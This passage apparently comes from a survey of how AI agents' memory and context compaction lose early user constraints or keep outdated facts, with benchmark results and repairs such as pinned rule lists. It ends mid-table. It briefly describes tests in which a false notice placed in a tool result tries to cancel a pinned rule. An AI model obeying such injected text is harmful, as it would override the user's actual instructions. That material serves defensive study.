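P is the share of required current memories that the reply includes, and F is the share of outdated memories that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated memories to avoid divided by the number of items checked. Suppose a reply should reflect four current preferences and avoid two old ones. If it includes all four but also uses one old preference, then P = 1, F = 1/2 and λ = 2/6, and the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

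Averaged over the three periods, the scores out of 100 were:

| Systems | Recall | Recommendation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models, standard setting | 22 | 48 | 4 |
| The same models with extended reasoning | 22 | 51 | 5 |
| Six memory agents | 40 | 46 | 9 |

The language models had only the history that fit in their context windows. They recalled about half as much as the memory agents, yet did slightly better at recommendations. The comparison is uneven because the memory agents all used GPT-4o mini to write their answers, and most of the language models were much newer.

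Uddin and colleagues suggest that many different recommendations can be acceptable, and that a model can guess a user's tastes from whatever part of the conversation it still has. A film suggestion can be good even if it overlooks one preference. But any recommendation that breaks the step-free rule is unacceptable, so a high average score for recommendations would be weak evidence that an agent will follow that rule.

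Across the three types of question, which together were worth a maximum of 300 points, the penalty lowered the memory agents' scores by an average of 18.2 points on the weekly histories and 29.5 on the quarterly ones. LangMem's quarterly total fell from 127.4 to 84.0. Of 25 faulty recommendations that the researchers examined by hand, 16 relied on outdated preferences, which is the reverse of losing an early constraint, and seven reflected only some of the relevant preferences.

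The scoring is also more lenient than a user might be. In the example above, one outdated preference lowered the score by only 17 points, but if that preference were for a food the user can no longer eat, the whole recommendation could be useless.

### Pass rates early and late in a task

If agents lose early information as they work, their results should get worse toward the end of a task. Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, tested this on 173 tasks in simulated personal apps, such as email and team chat. They grouped the tasks' 724 checkpoints into early, middle and late stages. GPT-5.4 mini carried out the tasks with each of four memory systems:

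| Memory system | How it supplies memories | Change from early to late |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Searches when the agent asks | −12.2 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | Searches a graph of stored facts | −3.8 points |
| Foresight | Predicts what the agent will need and fetches it in advance | −3.1 points |
| Hooks | Supplies a note when the agent's situation or next action matches a stored condition | −0.7 points |

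Mem0's pass rate fell from 35.8% to 23.6%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to early constraints, preferences and tool results leaving the agent's context. Late steps may also be harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why Mem0's rate fell so much further than the other systems', since they all faced the same steps. Adding searches at the steps that needed personal information raised Mem0's overall score from 29.5% to 35.3%, so missing memories had caused some of its failures.

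The stage results do not show which memories were missing, and Zhuang and colleagues did not rate how good the output looked. A case study in *Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at individual errors in shopping tasks where each product must be compatible with earlier purchases. Two agents failed to retrieve the fact that an earlier product contained gold, and they chose an incompatible unicorn-themed item. One agent's memory search returned only details of a different purchase. The other's returned notes from when the agent was looking for the earlier product, but not which product it bought.

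Those agents failed to retrieve a constraint and then made an unsuitable choice. Their memory systems ranked notes by meaning, so the case does not show that recency weighting caused the loss. Partial success on shopping tasks like these can also be misleading. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the best system earned 64.3% of the credit available for individual stages but completed only 8.7% of the tasks.

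### Complete-looking plans that fail for other reasons

Even when no memory is involved, an agent can write an impressive plan that fails. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents all the user's requirements in a single opening request. In the 120 travel tasks, the agent had to look up transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then write a minute-by-minute itinerary with a budget.

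The common-sense score covers eight areas, including opening hours, travel times and arithmetic. The user-requirements column gives the share of plans that met every personal requirement. The combined score is the average of the two, while a fully correct plan has no errors in either:

| Model, with reasoning | Common sense | User requirements | Combined | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 35.0% |
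| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 75.1% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 62.4% | 5.9% |

GPT-5.2 met all the user's requirements in 83.3% of its plans, but only 35.0% were fully correct. Another 48.3% met the requirements but had some other error, such as two activities at the same time or a visit to a closed museum.

Small error rates are enough to produce this gap. If GPT-5.2 passed each of the eight common-sense areas 88.5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct plan would be

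0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 0.31

That is close to the measured 35.0%. A plan can therefore be almost entirely right and still have a good chance of containing one error that makes it unusable.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 80 failed travel plans by Claude Opus 4.5. They counted 101 failures to fit the parts into a workable whole and 86 violations of conditions the user had not stated, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left.

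Newer models still have trouble, though not always with the same part of the task. In *TREK* (2026), 94.9% of GPT-5.6's travel plans contained no invented facts, and a traveller could physically carry out 86.3% of the plans. But only 50.7% met all the traveller's stated and implied needs, and 46.2% were feasible in every respect.

Better planning can remove many of these failures. *TriFlow* (2025) reports that the original TravelPlanner agent supplied complete information in 53% to 58% of its itineraries, but at most 1.1% passed every check. TriFlow collects the facts, builds a route, and then repairs any violations. Between 80% and 97% of its itineraries passed, depending on difficulty.

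*TripTailor* (2025), which assesses feasibility and quality separately, notes that a plan with a minor budget overrun can still be good. A checklist should therefore mark which requirements a plan must meet, such as the step-free rule, and which allow some leeway.

### The missing test and other explanations

No published study appears to trace the whole process by which memory that favours recent content loses an early constraint and leads to a polished recommendation the user cannot use. The closest experiments each cover part of it. Wang and colleagues' inbox test links lost instructions to deleted emails, but it measures actions rather than the quality of advice. Zhu and colleagues show early facts disappearing and replies that look complete but lack the right details, though they do not test constraints. Ye and colleagues test late recommendations against early constraints, but with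 the full history in view.

A direct test would give the same agent the conference task many times and change only how strongly its memory favours recent notes. The researchers would record whether the step-free rule was in the prompt when the agent chose the rooms. Graders who didn't know the rule would rate the plan's form, and a program would check every room for stairs. If stronger recency weighting left the rule out of the prompt more often and produced more upstairs sessions, while the ratings for form stayed the same, that would confirm that favouring recent notes can make the agent break an early constraint in a plan that still reads well.

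Until someone runs such a test, a polished plan with an upstairs session could have several other explanations:

- **Too many requirements at once.** In *COMPASS* (2025), a test of agents that help users choose among options, only the strongest models reliably handled eight or more strict requirements. Canaverde and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 11% over a long conversation with one constraint, and by more than 40% with several.
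- **A rule that is hard to carry out.** *ComplexIF* (2026) reports that models often fail single constraints, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. They can also forget an instruction about the end of a reply while they write the rest.
- **Missing information.** The agent may remember the rule but never check whether the building has an elevator.
- **Conflicting requirements.** If no step-free room is large enough, the agent may choose an upstairs one without telling the organizer about the conflict.
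- **Errors after planning.** The agent may choose the right room and book the wrong one, or the venue may move the session later.

*CHIME* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that learn from past tasks. A task can fail because of a bad plan, a mistake in carrying it out or a problem in the environment, and an agent that always blames the plan will store the wrong lesson from the last two kinds of failure. If the agent booked a suitable room and the venue then moved the session upstairs, remembering the step-free rule better would not have prevented the failure.

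## When old content wins over new

An agent can also give new content too little weight. A summary may be vague about what the agent just did, and a memory store may keep returning a fact or rule that no longer holds. Outdated preferences, for example, caused most of the faulty recommendations that Uddin and colleagues examined. Losing the step-free rule is the opposite error, so a developer who corrects for one kind can make the other worse.

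### How summaries weaken the latest events

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's next action changes when a summary replaces its latest steps. The agent, MiniMax-M3, used code to control the simulated apps in AppWorld. The same model wrote the summaries, using OpenClaw's prompt.

At each compaction after the first, the agent has an earlier summary and the steps it has taken since. The researchers prepared three versions of this history and compared the agent's behaviour under each with its behaviour under the full history:

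| What the agent saw | Distance from full-history behaviour |
|---|---|
| The earlier summary, with the latest steps word for word | 0.149 |
| A new summary covering both | 0.233 |
| The earlier summary, without the latest steps | 0.289 |

For each version, they sampled 24 possible next actions without carrying any of them out. The distance is the total variation between two sets of choices:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × (sum of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all actions a)

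P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of samples in which the agent chose action a. Suppose the agent makes a payment in 18 of 24 samples and checks the balance in 6 when it has the full history, but does each 12 times when it has a summary. The distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.25. A distance of 0 means the same mix of actions, and 1 means no overlap. Two sets of 24 samples can differ a little by chance, so Min and colleagues corrected for that.

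Leaving out the latest steps moved behaviour 0.140 further from the full-history baseline than keeping them word for word. Summarizing them moved it 0.084 further, or 60% as much, so by this rough measure the summary preserved only about 40% of their influence.

The result from Min and colleagues is compatible with ConPACT, where late constraints survived summaries more often than early ones. ConPACT compares early and late sentences within the same summary, while Min and colleagues compare a summary of the latest steps with the steps themselves. Their result doesn't show that summarizing harms new events more than old ones. Even when the latest steps are intact, the distance of 0.149 remains because the older history was summarized.

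The change in behaviour led to more failed actions and repeated calls. At 590 compactions, the researchers restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with or without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed about 11 more times per 100, and the agent repeated more of its earlier calls, especially from the second action on.

Summaries also made it harder for the agent to recognize that it had finished. Min and colleagues went back to the last decision in each run and sampled ten next actions. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when the software had deleted the oldest turns. With a summary, it more often kept working or added an answer that the task did not call for. The test covers only moments at which a run had ended,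 so making the agent stop too early elsewhere would not lower a method's score.

### Why deleting old turns sometimes costs little

On 147 AppWorld tasks, deleting the oldest turns worked as well as summarizing them, or slightly better, at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Only at the tightest limit did summaries clearly win, with 72.8% of tasks completed against 42.2%. On a separate set of tasks with a 4,000-token limit, the better method depended on the model:

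| Model | Full history | Summaries | Oldest turns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 63.7% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 82.7% | 46.1% | 58.3% |

Deletion does limited harm here because the apps still hold most of what the agent has seen. If a deleted turn contained a contact's phone number, the agent can look it up again. The software also kept the user's original request in the prompt, so deletion could not remove a constraint stated there.

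The step-free rule has neither protection, because the organizer stated it in a later message at step 5 and no app or file contains it. The AppWorld results therefore support deleting old tool output, but not old instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a similar result for software repairs, where replacing old observations with placeholders matched summarizing at a lower cost. A coding agent, too, can usually reopen a file it needs again.

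### When an old lesson makes memory worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated an agent whose experience becomes misleading. The agent chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks, in four phases of 40. In the third phase, a different tool becomes the right one, and nothing tells the agent so. A fixed program makes the choices instead of a language model, which isolates the effect of the memory rules. Average success in that phase over 50 runs was:

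| What the memory does | Success |
|---|---|
| Keeps every lesson | 21% |
| Prefers the most recent lessons | About 21% |
| Replaces a lesson when another tool succeeds | 21% |
| Stores nothing | 31% |
| Clears everything after a failure | 80% |
| Withdraws only the lesson that results contradict (TEPA) | 95% |

The agent would have done better with no memory than with a memory that kept every lesson. Replacing old lessons did not help because that method records only successes. An agent that keeps choosing the old tool has no new success to record, so the old lesson stays. Preferring recent lessons probably failed for the same reason, since the most recent lesson still named the old tool.

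TEPA gives each lesson a key, such as the type of task, and counts the outcomes that support it (s) and contradict it (f). Its confidence in the lesson is

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws the lesson if q falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if the success rate over at least three recent outcomes falls below 34%. The second test matters most for a well-established lesson, because after 20 successes it would take 49 failures to bring q below 0.3, while a few failures in a row can trigger the second test. The agent succeeded on 95% of the 40 tasks, failing about two while the memory adjusted. TEPA archives withdrawn lessons in case they become correct again.

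Zhou and colleagues give a general condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that the system retrieves an outdated value, η the chance that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from everything in memory that is still correct. Memory is worse than none when

ξη > b

If the system retrieves an old value 60% of the time and the agent follows it half of those times, the agent acts on an old value 30% of the time. The rest of the memory then has to add more than 30 percentage points to be worth having.

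In a test with a real language model, TEPA again beat a memory that kept everything, but the other methods ranked differently. Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash on MemoryAgentBench questions about numbered facts, in which later statements replace earlier ones. Accuracy was 58.3% when the memory kept everything and 89.0% when it kept only the latest value of each fact, whether through TEPA or simple replacement. Simple replacement worked because the benchmark states each new value outright. Clearing the memory after a failure, which came second in the simulation, gave 58.0%, and preferring recent notes in general gave 51.0%.

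Replacing a value depends on knowing which notes concern the same thing. Corrupting 20% of the keys in the simulation reduced TEPA's success from 95% to 78%. On questions that required several linked facts, TEPA scored 4%, compared with 8% for a memory that kept everything. On a very long history, TEPA scored 0%, compared with 35% for the memory that kept everything.

A key that is too broad could also delete a standing constraint. If the memory stores both the step-free rule and the later exception for the speakers' lounge under "stairs", the exception could cancel the rule for every room.

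### An old value beside its correction

A model can retrieve a correction and still answer with the outdated fact. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using 74 changed facts from the same benchmark. For each fact, they gave a model the newest statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In every error the model gave the old value, although they had told it in the prompt that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

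The old values may have won because the models already knew them. In one pair, the benchmark first names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and later names Thomas Kyd. A fairer test of the effect of age would use invented people and places, which a model can't already know about. Both models are also small by current standards.

Accuracy for Qwen2.5 fell from 45% to 32% when the researchers let the search return 512 tokens of statements instead of 64, even though the newest statement was present every time. *MemTrace* (2026) reports the same kind of failure across 13 memory configurations, where most errors remained even when the system could reach the relevant evidence.

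### Withdrawn rules that agents did not check

Standing constraints can become outdated too. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories about a business. One recorded that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and that the company should not use it again. The memory linked to its source record, and a newer record withdrew the ban. Each agent could open the sources for only two of the six memories before it had to respond to a competitor's price cut.

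When the memory included the ban, which looked settled, six Claude and GPT models opened the ban's source in 20.1% of episodes. Choosing two memories at random would have opened it in 33%. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the same memory, the models opened that source in 66.9% of episodes.

The agents still obeyed the ban in 77.3% of the episodes where a newer record had withdrawn it. They followed the correction in all 32 episodes where they had opened the source, and acted in line with it in only 2 of the other 118. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to open the critical source automatically, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150. For ten further models, it rose from 92 to 247 of 250.

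Adding the date of the latest source record to every memory did not measurably help. Three of the six memories had newer records, and the dates did not show which change mattered. A general instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the possible actions worked much better. In a store with three such memories, it raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150.

That store was a favourable case because the outdated rule happened to limit the most tempting action. The problem also shrank when agents could open more sources. When they could open four of the six, they chose the critical one 88.7% of the time. The stores were tiny and Nakayashiki made the rule outdated on purpose, so the results do not show how often this happens in practice.

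Obeying a withdrawn rule usually does less harm than losing a valid one. If the conference agent ignores the exception for the lounge, the organizer misses out on a pleasant upstairs room, but everyone can still attend every session.

### Updates that a question points to

Current systems do well when a conversation contains both the old and new values and the user asks for the current one. Each question in *LongMemEval*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), comes with a history of about 50 chat sessions and 115,000 tokens. The 78 knowledge-update questions are about facts that changed between sessions, and six of them cannot be answered from the history.

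*Chronos* (2026) reports scores of 96% and 100% on these questions for its two configurations, and 83% to 95% for competing systems. *MutMem* (August 2026) reports 67 correct out of the 72 answerable questions. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports 69 to 71 correct out of 72 with Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol reading the retrieved sessions.

The remaining differences are too small to rank these systems. When Chanhnourack had the same answers judged again, the verdict on one changed from correct to incorrect. He also developed his system on the benchmark's own questions, so it may do less well on new ones.

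The scores would be lower if the questions were less direct. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 cases in which a new fact invalidates an old one without openly contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that then suggests a cycling route has found the old habit but missed its connection to the injury. The best model was right 55.2% of the time.

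*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) later tested several memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna and its own scoring. On STALE, a simple method that put the recent history in the prompt scored 69.8%, while the four dedicated memory systems scored 36.4% to 56.5%.

Goel and colleagues also tested direct requests to change a stored fact. No system succeeded on more than 6 of the 164 requests. The standard was strict because the agent had to know the original answer and then give only the new answer to questions about facts that depended on the change. By contrast, the scoring for knowledge-update questions accepts a reply that also mentions the old value, so an agent can pass with both versions still in its memory.

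### Which way the error goes

The direction of the error depends on what the content is and how the memory handles it:

| Kind of content | Kind of memory | Direction of error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing constraint, still in force | Summary | Old content is lost | In ConPACT, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the first message and 80% from the latest |
| Standing constraint, withdrawn | Short notes with links to sources | Old content wins | Agents obeyed the old rule in 77.3% of episodes (Nakayashiki) |
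| Changing fact, update implied | Recent history or a store | Old content often wins | 36% to 70% correct on STALE (Goel and colleagues) |
| Changing fact, update stated | Store that keeps every version | Old content often wins | 58% correct, against 89% with replacement (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Changing fact, update stated | Careful retrieval and a strong model | Few errors | 69 to 71 of 72 correct (Chanhnourack) |
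| Latest event | Summary | New content loses influence | Distance of 0.233, against 0.149 word for word (Min and colleagues) |

A single recency weight cannot correct all of these. Suppose a search ranks notes by

score = similarity + w × recency

and the conference agent makes two searches, with these invented values:

| Search | Note it needs | Competing note |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the rooms | Step-free rule: similarity 0.80, recency 0.1 | Seats in each room: similarity 0.74, recency 0.9 |
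| Caterer's price per head | New quote, $46: similarity 0.78, recency 0.7 | Old quote, $40: similarity 0.86, recency 0.3 |

The step-free rule ranks first only if 0.80 + 0.1w is greater than 0.74 + 0.9w, so w must be below 0.075. The new quote ranks first only if 0.78 + 0.7w is greater than 0.86 + 0.3w, so w must be above 0.2. No value of w satisfies both conditions. Fetching more notes would bring back all four, but then the model would have to choose between the two prices, as in Poikarayil and colleagues' test.

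No such weight helps with two other rows. If the organizer stated two rules at step 5 and has since withdrawn one, both rules are the same age and get the same bonus. A search weight also doesn't affect how a summary describes the latest events.

Goel and colleagues' results show the limits of relying on recent content. Putting the recent history in the prompt was the best method on STALE, but it was the worst of the five memory methods on BEAM, another memory benchmark, when the histories were a million tokens long. At that length, most of each history did not fit in the space allowed, and the method scored 29.9%, while the others scored between 44.9% and 59.7%.

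*MoM* (2026) uses dates more selectively. When two retrieved passages are similar and have different dates, a model checks whether they give different values for what the user asked about. The system drops the earlier passage only if they do. The new catering quote would replace the old one, but the step-free rule would stay regardless of its age because nothing contradicts it.

The dropped passage may still be useful later, for example if the organizer asks how much the price has gone up. *PACMI* (2026) therefore recommends keeping outdated memories as historical records and rechecking other memories that depended on them. Both approaches require the system to detect that something has changed, which is difficult when the user mentions only a broken leg.

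## Ways to keep early constraints in force

No single recency weight can both protect the step-free rule and favour the newest catering quote, so researchers have tested ways to handle standing constraints separately. These methods apply when the user states a rule, when the agent compacts its history, when stored notes enter the prompt, or just before the agent acts.

### Recording rules as the user states them

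Wang and colleagues built an extractor that reads each user message as it arrives and copies lasting constraints into a list outside the conversation. It runs on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, without extra training. The model also receives the assistant's previous reply, which helps it interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the current list, so it can skip duplicates.

The model records an instruction only if it would clearly still apply when the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. It writes the constraint as one sentence and saves a short quotation from the user as evidence. At each compaction, the software adds the whole list of constraints after the summary.

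Averaged over six ways of shortening the history, the results were:

| Measure | WildChat | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints kept in the shortened history | 1.1% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Constraints kept in the list | 90.3% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Compliance without the list | 53.9% | 54.4% | 53.7% |
| Compliance with the list | 93.4% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Compliance with the original constraint added after compaction | 94.4% | 98.4% | 96.0% |

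The list worked almost as well as repeating the constraint itself. Extraction is also fast, because the extractor reads only the user's messages. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds on WildChat, where a history that long has hundreds of user messages, and 0.03 seconds on OpenResearcher, where it has one.

In the conference example, if the list includes the step-free rule 93% of the time and the agent always follows a rule it can see, the chance of at least one upstairs session falls from about 97% to about 7%.

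However, the extractor may do less well on the organizer's sentence. The planted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it obvious that they should last. The step-free rule has no such phrase, and the extractor's prompt excludes instructions that apply only to the current task. A developer could instead have the model decide whether an instruction might affect a later step of the same task.

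The extractor was also weakest on rules about what the agent may do, such as that it may draft emails but not send them. It caught 88% of these, compared with 97% of preferences. The scores do not measure how many passing remarks it mistakenly recorded as rules.

Compliance may also fall as the agent keeps working. Wang and colleagues tested the first request after compaction, when the list was directly above it. By the time the conference agent assigns rooms, many steps may separate the list from the decision. Software can keep the list close by placing it near the end of the prompt each time it calls the model.

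### Pinning the exact wording

In Chen's tests of pinning, the software kept the rule in a separate buffer, restored it word for word after every compaction, and checked that it was still in the prompt. Ordinary compaction led to violations in 57 of 189 episodes, but pinning led to none. A larger run of 270 episodes with pinning also had no violations, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 1.4% for the violation rate. The pinned rule used about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

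Pinning did not make the agents refuse more permitted requests. Chen tested seven requests that resembled forbidden ones, such as emailing someone inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. Three models completed 99% of them with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in the full history. Adding 15 unrelated pinned rules did not lead to violations.

According to Chen, pinning still has two weaknesses. It works only for rules that the software can extract as quotable statements, so it misses unstated expectations. It can also fail when a message falsely claims authority to cancel a rule, because the model cannot verify that claim from the text alone.

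Pinning would probably also be less reliable over longer stretches of work. Chen's agents made only one tool call after compaction. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, where the agent kept working until its context filled up again, restating the instruction to wait did not prevent every deletion.

Software can enforce a rule directly if a program can check it. If the deletion tool in the inbox test had required the user's approval, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, whatever was in its prompt. A booking tool could reject any room that the venue lists as upstairs without an elevator.

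### What Claude Code preserves

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, puts some text back after compaction. Anthropic tells developers to use a file called CLAUDE.md, in the project's main folder, for rules that must persist. The agent loads rules for particular folders or file types only when it works on a matching file, and compaction later summarizes them along with the conversation.

The software also re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent sees only its location. Choosing files by when they were last modified also favours recent content, so if the organizer's requirements were in a file that nobody had edited since step 5, five more recently modified files could take its place.

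Users can also save instructions as skills, which the agent loads when it needs them. According to Anthropic, when a user compacts the conversation by hand, the skills the agent has already used are restored, but the list of available skills is not. The agent could therefore miss a rule in a skill it has not yet used.

The conference organizer would therefore have to put the step-free rule in CLAUDE.md, not just type it into the chat.

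### Telling the agent what compaction removed

Software can also show the agent what is missing, which gives it a reason to search its saved history. Woolford and Suzuki tested this with transparent-compact-pi, a tool that Woolford designed. It keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible writing word for word, reduces tool calls to short labels, and deletes tool results and private reasoning. It then adds a note with a list of the kinds of content it removed, a warning to check earlier claims, and instructions for searching the full record.

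The test used the coding session in which the agent had chosen an approach just before its first compaction. The agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs with this tool, compared with 13 of 35 after an ordinary summary and 12 of 35 with another tool that shortens the history without using a model.

The note may not explain the improvement. When Woolford and Suzuki removed it, the agent kept to its plan in 20 of 35 runs, which was not significantly different from the result with the note (p = 0.18), though the test could have detected only a large effect. The note did seem to change what the agent searched for. With the note, 8 of 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without it. Six of those eight searches returned the original plan, and the agent followed it in five of the six runs.

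The tool's most useful feature for standing constraints is probably that it keeps the user's messages, much as Mistral Vibe does. Short messages take up little space, but long pasted documents take up more. Woolford and Suzuki did not directly test whether keeping these messages protects a user's rules, because they measured whether the agent stuck to its own decision.

Products differ in how they present summaries to their agents. After compaction, Claude Code adds a warning that the summary may be out of date and the location of the full transcript, but it also asks the agent to continue "as if the break never happened". Min and Chen report that Hermes, an open-source agent, labels its summaries as background, "NOT as active instructions". That label may discourage the agent from carrying out a to-do item that the summarizer invented. But it also applies to any genuine user rule in the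 summary, which is another reason to keep such rules in a separate list.

### Presenting stored rules as instructions

An agent may fetch a rule and still treat it as a passing remark. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested this with 20 scenarios in which a user mentions a rule once and later asks for work the rule covers. In one, a developer discussing an outage says that every public endpoint, where other programs can send requests, must limit how often they do so. The developer later asks for a password-reset endpoint. The agent had a note of the rule in its prompt but built the endpoint without a limit and only suggested adding one at the end.

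The memory system fetched the passage containing the rule in all 20 scenarios, but the agent followed the rule in only seven. In 12 of the 13 failures, the agent had the user's original words in its prompt.

Liu and colleagues then added one model call that picked out up to six standing instructions from the fetched notes. The software placed these at the top of the prompt, under a heading explaining that they were still in force and applied even if the request did not mention them. As a comparison, the researchers used the same extra call to write a general summary of the notes. The table shows how many rules the agent followed, out of those the grader scored:

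| What the agent received | Original scenarios | Hardest scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched notes only | 10 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Notes with a general summary on top | 8 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Notes with labelled instructions on top | 18 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

In the original scenarios, the labelled instructions clearly helped and the general summary did not. The hardest scenarios contained more conversations, some on subjects close to the rule, and there the summary alone recovered much of the loss. The labelled instructions did 12 percentage points better than the summary in these scenarios, but Liu and colleagues do not interpret differences below about 15 points.

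The headings also differed in that only the one above the instructions included a sentence telling the agent to apply them. The gain may therefore come from that sentence as well as from selecting the rules. The agent's main prompt already included a reminder to apply remembered conventions, which suggests that a general reminder was not enough.

The extra call adds about 900 characters to each prompt. Liu and colleagues present it as a way to diagnose the problem rather than a finished method. The call also cannot help if the search misses the rule. In the original scenarios, the history had ten sessions and the system fetched ten passages, so a miss was unlikely. In the hardest scenarios, the system found the rule in 17 of 20.

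Showing all ten fetched passages in full also helped. Compared with showing three in full and seven as notes, it raised the share of rules followed by 13 percentage points in each of two runs.

### Reminders just before an action

A second model can monitor the agent and remind it of a rule when the rule matters. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with a memory agent in *Remember When It Matters*. At every step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes. It updates the notes, then either writes a short reminder for the main agent's next step or adds nothing.

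The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. When it assisted Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 37.6% to 45.9%, a gain of seven tasks out of 85. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, the rate rose from 55.0% to 61.8%, a gain of 19 tasks out of 278. When Opus assisted another copy of Opus, the gains were two tasks on Terminal-Bench and seven on τ²-Bench.

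In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, although the records showed an ordinary membership. Working alone, Sonnet awarded compensation based on the claim. With the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on the records. Useful reminders often came just before the agent changed a record. The conference agent would need a reminder about stairs at the same point.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the memory agent's choice of when to speak made a difference. With Sonnet doing the work on τ²-Bench, the results were:

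| Help Sonnet received | Tasks solved, out of 278 | Average of the three service areas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 57.5% |
| Reminders when the memory agent chose | 170 | 64.3% |
| A reminder at every step | 171 | 63.5% |
| All the stored notes at every step | 163 | 61.5% |
| Reminders from a model with no stored notes | 169 | 61.0% |
| Ordinary retrieval with Mem0 | 169 | 62.1% |

Selective reminders were not clearly better than constant ones. Sonnet solved one more task with constant reminders, but selective reminders scored slightly higher when each service area counted equally. Ordinary retrieval also came close. Reminders without stored notes helped almost as much as the full system, so some of the benefit may come from having a stronger model review Sonnet's work.

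This method adds at least one call to a leading model at every step, or at least 400 calls for the conference. A smaller model could do the same job with less compute, but it needs training. Without training, Qwen3.5-27B made another agent slightly worse on a separate set of terminal tasks. After training, it raised that agent's success on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks. A system could also prepare reminders in advance, as T-Mem does by storing each note with descriptions of situations in which it might matter.

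Most of the remaining failures involved poor judgement about what to raise. The memory agent sometimes presented a guess as fact, repeated information the main agent already had, or caused unnecessary checks.

### When a pinned rule is out of date

A rule that is harder to lose is also harder to withdraw. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds constraints but has no step for changing or removing them. If the organizer cancelled the step-free rule, the old entry would return after every compaction. If they made an exception for the speakers' lounge, the list would contain both the rule and the exception, and the agent would have to reconcile them.

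A cancellation elsewhere in the conversation may not override a pinned rule. When Chen put a notice in a tool result saying that the rule no longer applied, agents broke the pinned rule in only 2% of runs. That protects against false notices, but a genuine one delivered the same way would probably have as little effect. The software therefore needs to change the list of pinned rules when the user withdraws one. Liu and colleagues recommend letting users see and remove what the system remembers.

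Expiry should depend on events, not age. The step-free rule should last until the conference ends or the organizer changes it.

The list should also record where each rule came from, so that the agent can check whether it still applies, which Nakayashiki's agents often failed to do. Recording sources also makes it possible to catch rules that a summarizer invented. Min and Chen had a second model check whether each entry in a summary came from a tool result or the previous summary, and deleted any that came from neither. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, this raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%. The check adds one inexpensive request per compaction.

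To protect user rules, the filter would need to also count user messages as sources. It leaves out the user's opening request because that request stays in the prompt anyway. But the organizer stated the step-free rule in a later message, so the filter could delete a correct summary entry about stairs.

### A constraint list for the conference

The following procedure combines the repairs and adds steps for changing a rule:

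```
Each entry contains:
    text:    the user's own words
    source:  the message they came from
    scope:   the decisions they cover
    status:  active, replaced, withdrawn or expired
    expiry:  the event that ends the rule, or none

When the user sends a message, for each lasting instruction:
    compare it with active entries of overlapping scope
    if it cancels an entry:      mark the entry withdrawn
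    if it changes an entry:      mark the old one replaced, add the new one
    if it makes an exception:    narrow the old entry's scope, note the source
    if it is new:                add it as active
    if its effect is unclear:    keep the old entry and ask the user

When an expiry event happens:
    mark the entry expired

Before every model call:
    put all active entries near the end of the prompt,
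    under the heading "Standing instructions, still in force"

Before an action that is hard to undo:
    check it against every active entry whose scope covers it
    if it breaks a rule:         block it
    if the answer is unknown:    look it up or ask the user
```

Only the user, or someone the user has authorized, can change the list. Text in a web page or tool result cannot. In the conference example, the list would work like this:

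| Step | What happens | Effect on the step-free entry |
|---|---|---|
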